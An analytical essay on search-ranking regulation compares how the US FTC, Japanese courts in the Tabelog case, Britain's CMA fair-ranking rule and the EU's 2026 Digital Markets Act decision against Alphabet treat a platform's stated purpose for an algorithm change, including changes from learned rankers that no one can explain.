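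## What search regulation shows

A website that falls in Google's results doesn't receive a notice like the one a refused borrower gets. Disputes over search rankings usually begin when a company changes its algorithm, somebody loses traffic, and the company replies that it made the change to help users. The US Federal Trade Commission and Japan's courts have accepted that reply, and Britain has written a rule that gives the company's stated purpose a formal role. In the EU, Google received an adverse decision in July 2026 despite having a good purpose.

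### The FTC's inquiry into motive

In January 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed an investigation into "search bias". Shopping, travel and other specialised search sites had complained that Google displayed its own boxes of results above the ordinary links and deliberately pushed rival sites down. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), a key issue was whether Google had changed its results mainly to exclude competitors or to improve its product. The commissioners concluded that Google's main aim was to improve its product, and that any harm to rivals was "incidental to that purpose".

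Staff had reviewed more than nine million pages of documents, questioned executives and run their own economic analyses. Four kinds of evidence counted in Google's favour:

- Google typically tested how its own content affected the quality of its results, and went on monitoring it.
- It moved that content down when a high position made the page worse for users.
- Data on clicks suggested that users benefited from the changes.
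- Other general search engines had adopted many similar designs.

The second piece of evidence is the most persuasive, because a company interested only in promoting itself would have left its own content at the top. The clicks are weaker evidence, since people click on whatever is at the top. So are the rivals' designs, because a competitor with its own shopping service has the same motive to promote it.

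Google had also removed all but one or two comparison-shopping sites from the first page of results for shopping searches, and the demoted sites lost a lot of traffic. The FTC accepted that this arguably weakened them as rivals. But it said the change "could reasonably be viewed" as an improvement because the first page now showed a greater variety of websites. That is a lower standard than proving that the results were better. The commissioners would not second-guess a design when the company had offered plausible justifications and ample evidence for them, because reasonable algorithms can rank the same website differently.

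So a purpose justified a range of possible rankings, and Google's fell within it. This was enough for the FTC, which had to decide whether Google had broken competition law, not whether any particular site deserved its place. But in its closing letter, the FTC (2013) warned that closing the investigation did not mean it had found that no violation occurred.

This method examines what people knew and wanted when they launched a change, so no one has to read the model's weights. A company with an opaque ranker can keep records of that as easily as a company with a formula. But honest records can't reveal a harm that nobody noticed. If a network had learned to demote rival shopping sites because of a quirk in its training data, Google's documents would still have shown engineers trying to improve the results.

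### Tabelog's discount for chains

Tabelog is a Japanese restaurant site that scores restaurants out of five, based on users' votes. In May 2019 its operator, Kakaku.com, changed the scoring algorithm, and the scores of chain restaurants fell. Jones Day's *Japanese Court Holds That a Customer-Review Algorithm Change Abused "Superior Bargaining Power"* (2022) describes the change as a "discount" on chains, which favoured small family-run restaurants. Hanryumura, a Korean barbecue chain with 21 outlets, lost an average of 0.2 points per outlet and sued for about 600 million yen.

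The Tokyo District Court awarded it 38.4 million yen in June 2022. The presiding judge held that the rating system had "inflicted unfair disadvantages" and that this was an abuse of Tabelog's stronger bargaining position, according to Jiji Press' *食べログ評価下げ「優越地位乱用」 独禁法違反、3840万円賠償命令*. At the court's request, Japan's competition authority had advised that such a change could be an abuse. But the court refused to order Kakaku.com to stop using the algorithm because the damage to sales might not last, as diners would come to take the change into account (The Japan Times, 2022).

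Kakaku.com argued that giving a restaurant a score isn't a transaction with that restaurant. As the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu explains, Tabelog also scores restaurants that have no business relationship with it, and paying for membership doesn't raise a score. Kakaku.com also defended the change by its purpose, arguing that it had made the change in users' interests and that restaurants should expect scores to move.

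In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment. Nordot reports that the court agreed Tabelog had the stronger bargaining position but found no abuse. Particle.news' *Japan's Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform's Win* reports that the judges found the adjustment had "rational aims", and that the Supreme Court has since dismissed the chain's appeal.

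Less is known about the evidence in this case than in the FTC's. Chambers' *The Rise of Antitrust Private Enforcement in Japan* relies on press reports of the 2022 judgment because the order was sealed. The evidence matters because "in users' interests" could support a discount for chains, a bonus for chains or neither. A convincing defence of the discount would need a reason specific to chains, such as evidence that diners' votes for chains overstate how much they enjoy the food.

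Kakaku.com knew that it was lowering the scores of chain restaurants, so a court could ask why. A learned ranker could lower them too without anyone having intended it, and the operator would then have no purpose to give the court. After the 2022 ruling, Jones Day (2022) advised platforms in Japan to weigh the interests of those affected by an algorithm update and to document its benefits. The advice is still sensible after the reversal, but an operator can follow it only for effects it has looked for. To find this one, it would have to compare the scores of chains and independents before release.

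### Britain's requirement of "objective" criteria

In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA imposed a ranking rule on 17 June 2026. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's factsheet *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The rule covers unpaid results, including those in Google's AI-written answers (AI Overviews and AI Mode), but not advertisements.

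The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It requires Google to rank by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google may not take into account whether a publisher, meaning anyone who puts content on the web, has:

- advertised on Google;
- made other commercial agreements with it;
- kept its content out of Google's AI features;
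- exercised legal rights against Google.

Google must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent services from other companies, except during a trial period of up to six months for new features.

The notice doesn't define "objective". Several companies, including the travel sites Skyscanner and Trainline, asked the CMA to define it more clearly and to base it on standards that outsiders could verify. In its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA answered that the word's plain meaning was clear enough.

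A criterion might be called objective in at least two senses, either because it doesn't depend on anyone's whim or because other people can check it. Almost any weight fitted to data meets the first test, but the inside of a neural network mostly fails the second. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* are closer to the first sense. They explain that ranking decisions should rest on factors that give users the most relevant and high-quality results. It remains open whether relevance should be determined by searchers' judgments, expert ratings or click logs, and the Baidu data showed that these can disagree.

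The list of forbidden considerations is more precise, but a learned ranker can still produce the results it is meant to prevent, without anyone intending it. Suppose companies that advertise on Google become better known, and people click on familiar names. A ranker trained on those clicks could rank advertisers higher without receiving any data on who advertises. It is unclear whether Google would then be taking advertising into account. A trade association raised the general issue at a meeting in February 2026, when it asked whether the rule would cover policies that discriminate only in their effects. The CMA's *Search SMS* (2026), a summary of the meeting, records that staff said Google would have to demonstrate that it complied and gave two examples of forbidden conduct, both deliberate.

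The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, reported no direct evidence that Google's individual ranking decisions were unfair, but a footnote added that the CMA had not carried out a detailed assessment such as an algorithmic audit. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) treats the lack of evidence as a finding in its favour, because the CMA had spent a year collecting data and documents and hearing from Google's engineers and executives. Such an inquiry is good for finding out what people intended, but less useful for finding out what a ranker favours.

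Some publishers suspected that Google had boosted Reddit after the two companies signed a data deal in February 2024. Google replied that it had started promoting first-person content in November 2023, before the deal, because users wanted it. The timing supports Google, though there was another update in August 2024, after the deal. A paired test could go further by comparing how the ranker treats Reddit with how it treats similar forums that have no deal with Google. The CMA told the February meeting that it hadn't done even a spot-check.

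### Changes that Google can explain

The second part of the British rule requires Google to announce *material changes* to its ranking in advance. There are two kinds.

| | Actionable change | Significant and explainable change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Publishers may be able to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking | It may shift rankings significantly, and Google can explain it |
| Minimum notice | 30 business days | 15 business days |
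| One of the CMA's examples | A policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button | The introduction of BERT |

For the second kind, the notes specify that Google must be able to explain "both what is changing and why".

BERT is a neural language model that Google added to its search engine in 2019. Google's announcement said the model would help it understand how small words change the meaning of a search. For example, someone asking whether a Brazilian traveller to the US needs a visa had been getting pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Google explained what was changing and why without accounting for any of the model's hundred million or more internal numbers. By choosing BERT as an example, the CMA has made clear that a company can explain a change to its ranking without being able to explain its model.

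The CMA's expectations of Google are close to the argument from purpose. When Google changes its key ranking criteria, the CMA expects it to publish "the outcome or objective of an intended change, but not any proxy signals". A publisher would learn, for example, that Google wants to reward first-hand experience, but not how Google measures it. The information must also help publishers understand how the change is likely to affect rankings, as far as Google can reasonably foresee.

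The idea of an explainable change came from Google. The CMA's January draft would have required notice of changes "made to meet a specific policy objective", such as preventing spam, or to comply with regulation. Google said it didn't know what the first phrase meant in practice and called it too vague to create a duty. That objection fits poorly with Google's own defence of its ranking, which relies on the ranking's purpose. Google made a better point about regulation. Ranking reliable pages highly helps it meet its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, but that doesn't mean it makes every quality improvement "to comply" with the Act. A change can serve several purposes, and Google may not have made it for all of them.

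### Changes that nobody can explain

Suppose Google retrains part of its ranker on newer data. The results improve in tests, but hundreds of sites fall in the rankings, and no engineer can work out why those sites fell. Publishers can't do anything about the change, so it isn't actionable. If Google can't explain it, it isn't "explainable" either, and so it isn't material, however large its effects. Google wouldn't have to announce it, and publishers couldn't use the formal process for reporting harm to a market, which covers only material changes.

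The change would still face some scrutiny. The ban on discrimination applies to every ranking decision. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) also requires Google to describe in its compliance reports the changes it judged not to be material, and to give a broad reason for each judgment. The first report is due on 17 January 2027. So the CMA should at least learn of the retraining, and it could use its formal powers to demand more information.

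The rule's scope therefore depends on what counts as explaining a change. If Google has to explain why particular kinds of site fell, many updates to a learned ranker could fall outside the rule, and a company that understood its ranker less would have fewer changes to announce. If Google only has to explain what it did and what it hoped to achieve, "we retrained the model on newer data so that results keep up with events" is an explanation, and almost every change would be covered. The BERT example supports the second reading. Kroll would presumably prefer it, because somebody always decides to launch a change and can be asked why.

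The second reading closes the loophole but may produce announcements that contain very little information. PPC Land's *British news publishers face brutal rankings collapse in Google update* (2026) describes a "core update", a broad revision of the ranking, which Google began on 11 December 2025. Google called it "a regular update designed to better surface relevant, satisfying content" from all types of sites. The analytics firm Sistrix measured these changes in visibility.

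| | Points lost | Score afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 30 | 228.9 | 12% |
| The Telegraph | 19 | 43.9 | 30% |
| The New York Times | 12 | 53.3 | 18% |

With three weeks' notice of that sentence, the newspapers would have known that something was coming, but not why the Telegraph would lose a larger share of its visibility than the Guardian. To make the notices useful, a regulator could ask Google to add what its tests had shown, such as which types of site tended to rise and fall. Google would have plenty of results to draw on, since it ran over 800,000 tests in 2023, about 15,000 of them on live traffic.

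American credit law takes the opposite approach. In guidance it has since withdrawn, the CFPB said that a lender that couldn't give accurate reasons for a refusal couldn't use the model. Under the British rule, Google can launch a change it can't explain, and it then has fewer duties to publishers. A practical argument for the difference is that Google made more than 4,500 changes to its search engine in 2023, and most of them move a site a few places at most. But a lost position can matter more to a small business than a refused credit card does to a shopper.

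### Complaints that have to accept the purpose

The third part of the British rule lets publishers report that a material change is distorting a UK market or otherwise harming it, but only if the effect "does not reflect the purpose of the material change" as Google explained that purpose. The notes exclude feedback on the purpose itself and feedback solely about one publisher's place relative to another's. If at least 50 publishers send feedback within 30 business days of the end of a rollout, Google must pass the details to the CMA. The CMA may then discuss remedies with Google, but without "second-guessing the policy objective".

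Two policies that publishers complained about show how this could work. Google's policy on *site reputation abuse* targets companies that place their content on a well-regarded website to benefit from that site's ranking. A provider of discount coupons told the CMA that the policy had cost it more than 80% of its UK turnover, while stand-alone coupon sites were unaffected. If the provider worked by placing its coupons on other companies' sites, the policy had its intended effect, and the complaint would probably fail. A newspaper that wrote its own coupon pages and lost traffic because Google misclassified them would have a better case.

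The other policy is SafeSearch, which blurs or filters explicit content. Specialist retailers of sexual wellness products complained that Google restricts their pages but not those of Amazon or Boots, which sell the same or similar items. Some reported that traffic and sales had fallen by as much as 20%. The retailers can accept the purpose of protecting children from explicit images and still argue that treating specialist and general shops differently does nothing to serve it. Google answers that SafeSearch filters explicit content for under-18s and for adults who choose it, and doesn't remove any website from search. Comparing similar product pages from both kinds of shop would help to show whether the images explain the difference.

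A publisher whose site falls in the rankings can use Google's stated purpose to challenge the change only if that purpose is precise. If Google announces that a change is meant to surface "relevant, satisfying content", it can say that any site that fell had less satisfying content. The publisher can't question the purpose and would struggle to prove that the effect lies outside it. Google therefore has a reason to state its purposes broadly, and the rule has no penalty specifically for vagueness. The CMA can still object that a broad statement isn't "sufficient information".

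The timing of the announcements helps publishers. Google must publish the purpose of a change before the rollout begins, so it can't choose one afterwards to fit the complaints. But it will already have its own test results by then, and could write the purpose with those in mind.

Google had a strong reason for asking that complaints be limited to inadvertent effects. When a policy targets spam, a "material impact" on spammers may be "the entire point of the policy". Without a limit, every site that fell in the rankings could demand an investigation. But the limit also protects a bad policy that works as intended. If Google announced a change to favour large brands over small ones, small brands could not use this process to object that the aim was unfair. They would have to show that the criteria weren't objective or broke the rule against discrimination.

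### What publishers asked for and what Google got

Publishers complained mainly about unexpected changes to Google's ranking. One specialised search provider estimated that responding to a complicated update could take 500 to 1,000 hours of staff time or more. Another publisher spent about £100,000 a year on tools to work out how Google ranks pages. Others said sudden changes made it hard to plan staffing and forecast revenue. Some wanted three to six months' notice of major changes.

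In February the CMA told a meeting of publishers that core updates would need 30 business days' notice. Under the final rule, an update that publishers can't respond to needs only 15 days, and only if Google can explain it. The CMA reasoned that extra notice is of little use to publishers who can't change their ranking. That seems only partly right, because a newspaper that can't prevent a fall in traffic could still put off hiring or adjust its budget.

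Google also objected successfully to outside checking. The January draft would have required an initial audit of Google's compliance, provisionally by an independent third party. Several publishers supported this because they doubted that Google followed its own policies. Google argued that teaching an auditor how its systems work would be slow and expensive, and offered to run an audit itself under the CMA's supervision. The CMA dropped the independent audit "in the first instance". Instead, it will review Google's implementation plan and compliance reports, and it can still commission an outside expert if it becomes concerned.

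Google argued that publishing its signals would help websites manipulate them, as it has also argued in its American appeal. The CMA accepted this. Its notes also let Google withhold commercial information that would seriously harm its business if published, but Google must then tell the CMA what it withheld and why.

The CMA rejected Google's alternative to the whole rule, which was a public promise to follow its existing policies, plus an annual report and a yearly meeting with publishers. One reason was that Google could change what it had promised by rewriting those policies. A legal duty at least limits how far an operator can revise a purpose it wrote itself.

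### The EU decision of July 2026

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing by the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had to comply from 7 March 2024. The Commission opened proceedings 18 days later, and Alphabet maintained in its next annual report that its existing measures were enough.

In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found Alphabet in breach because Google Search ranked Alphabet's own services above similar ones from others in comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, maps, translation, sports results and games. The Commission fined Alphabet and ordered it to end the breach and explain how it plans to comply, with periodic penalties if it doesn't.

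Google's motives were central in the American case, but not in this one. The Act makes the more favourable treatment itself unlawful, so the Commission didn't have to show that Google meant to exclude anyone, or that rivals or consumers had suffered. The Act has no general exception for a design that improves the product. It also requires the gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance, so Google had to show that it treated rivals equally.

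Purpose did come up in another sense. Article 6(5) protects rivals only against services that are distinct from the search engine. A box of flight offers might be such a service or just a way of laying out search results. The Commission judged each unit's purpose by its functions and the tasks people could carry out with it, not by user surveys. A box in which a traveller can compare fares and dates does the job of a flight-comparison site, whatever its designers call it or users think it is. This sense of purpose is closer to what philosophers call effect function, meaning what a thing does, than to what its makers intended.

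Functions are easier to verify than intentions, and verifying them doesn't depend on the wording of a survey. But they don't always clearly separate one service from another. A table of last night's football results does the same job as a sports website, and Google could also fairly describe it as the answer to a search. The more results like this count as separate services, the more often a search engine will have to consider whether it is favouring itself by answering a question directly.

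The FTC warned of this in 2013, when it said that condemning legitimate product improvements could harm consumers. The FTC and the European Commission examined similar conduct and reached opposite results, largely because they answered different questions. Someone who thinks Google's boxes help users can accept both the FTC's account of Google's motives and the European Commission's finding that Google favoured its own services.

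### Deferring to a purpose or testing the outcome

Here is how the British rule and Article 6(5) compare on the points that matter most to an operator with a learned ranker.

| | British Fair Ranking requirement | EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Whether the criteria are objective and the same for everyone | Whether Google's own services get better treatment |
| Role of the stated purpose | Limits what publishers can complain about | No defence |
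| Harm | Feedback must concern harm to a UK market | The Commission need not show any |
| Who must demonstrate compliance | Google | Google |

The two overlap, since the British rule also requires Google to judge its own services by the same criteria as everyone else's. *Reforms to Google's web search dominance could address a "fundamental asymmetry"* (University of Exeter, 2026) reports that researchers found "definitional ambiguities" in how the British proposal separates fair ranking from self-preferencing.

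A learned ranker can apply the same criterion to everyone and still favour its owner. Suppose a search engine has always placed its own flight service first and a rival's fourth, and the two suit travellers equally well. Position bias gives the engine's service far more clicks, so a ranker trained on those clicks will keep that service on top. The ranker scored both services by clicks, and nobody meant to favour either. The engine could plausibly tell the CMA that its criterion was objective and the same for both, but under Article 6(5) it would have to defend the result.

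An outcome test isn't enough on its own. If the engine's service suited 40% of travellers and the rival's 20%, the engine's might rank first because it is better. A difference in position is evidence of favouritism only when the two services are about equally good for the searcher, so the regulator needs to measure how good they are. It can't do this from the same click logs, but it could have the engine swap the two services at random for a while and ask travellers which served them better. The regulator would then be using the purpose of helping users as the standard for the test, and the engine couldn't cite that purpose as an excuse for failing.

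The burden of proof may matter more than the choice of test when nobody understands the ranker. The FTC needed reason to believe that Google had broken the law, so missing evidence favoured the company. If the company has to demonstrate compliance, missing evidence counts against it, which gives an operator that can't explain its ranker's weights a strong incentive to measure what the ranker does. Both the British and EU rules put that burden on Google. However, the CMA has so far asked mainly for descriptions of policies and processes, which an operator can provide without testing how its ranker behaves.

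Google's policy on site reputation abuse may show how far the two approaches differ in practice. Under the British feedback process, a coupon company that lost its traffic because the policy worked as intended has no grounds for complaint. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into the same policy under Article 6(5) and Article 6(12), which requires fair and non-discriminatory access to a gatekeeper's search engine. Google would have to defend how it treats publishers in that investigation, even if the policy did what Google announced.
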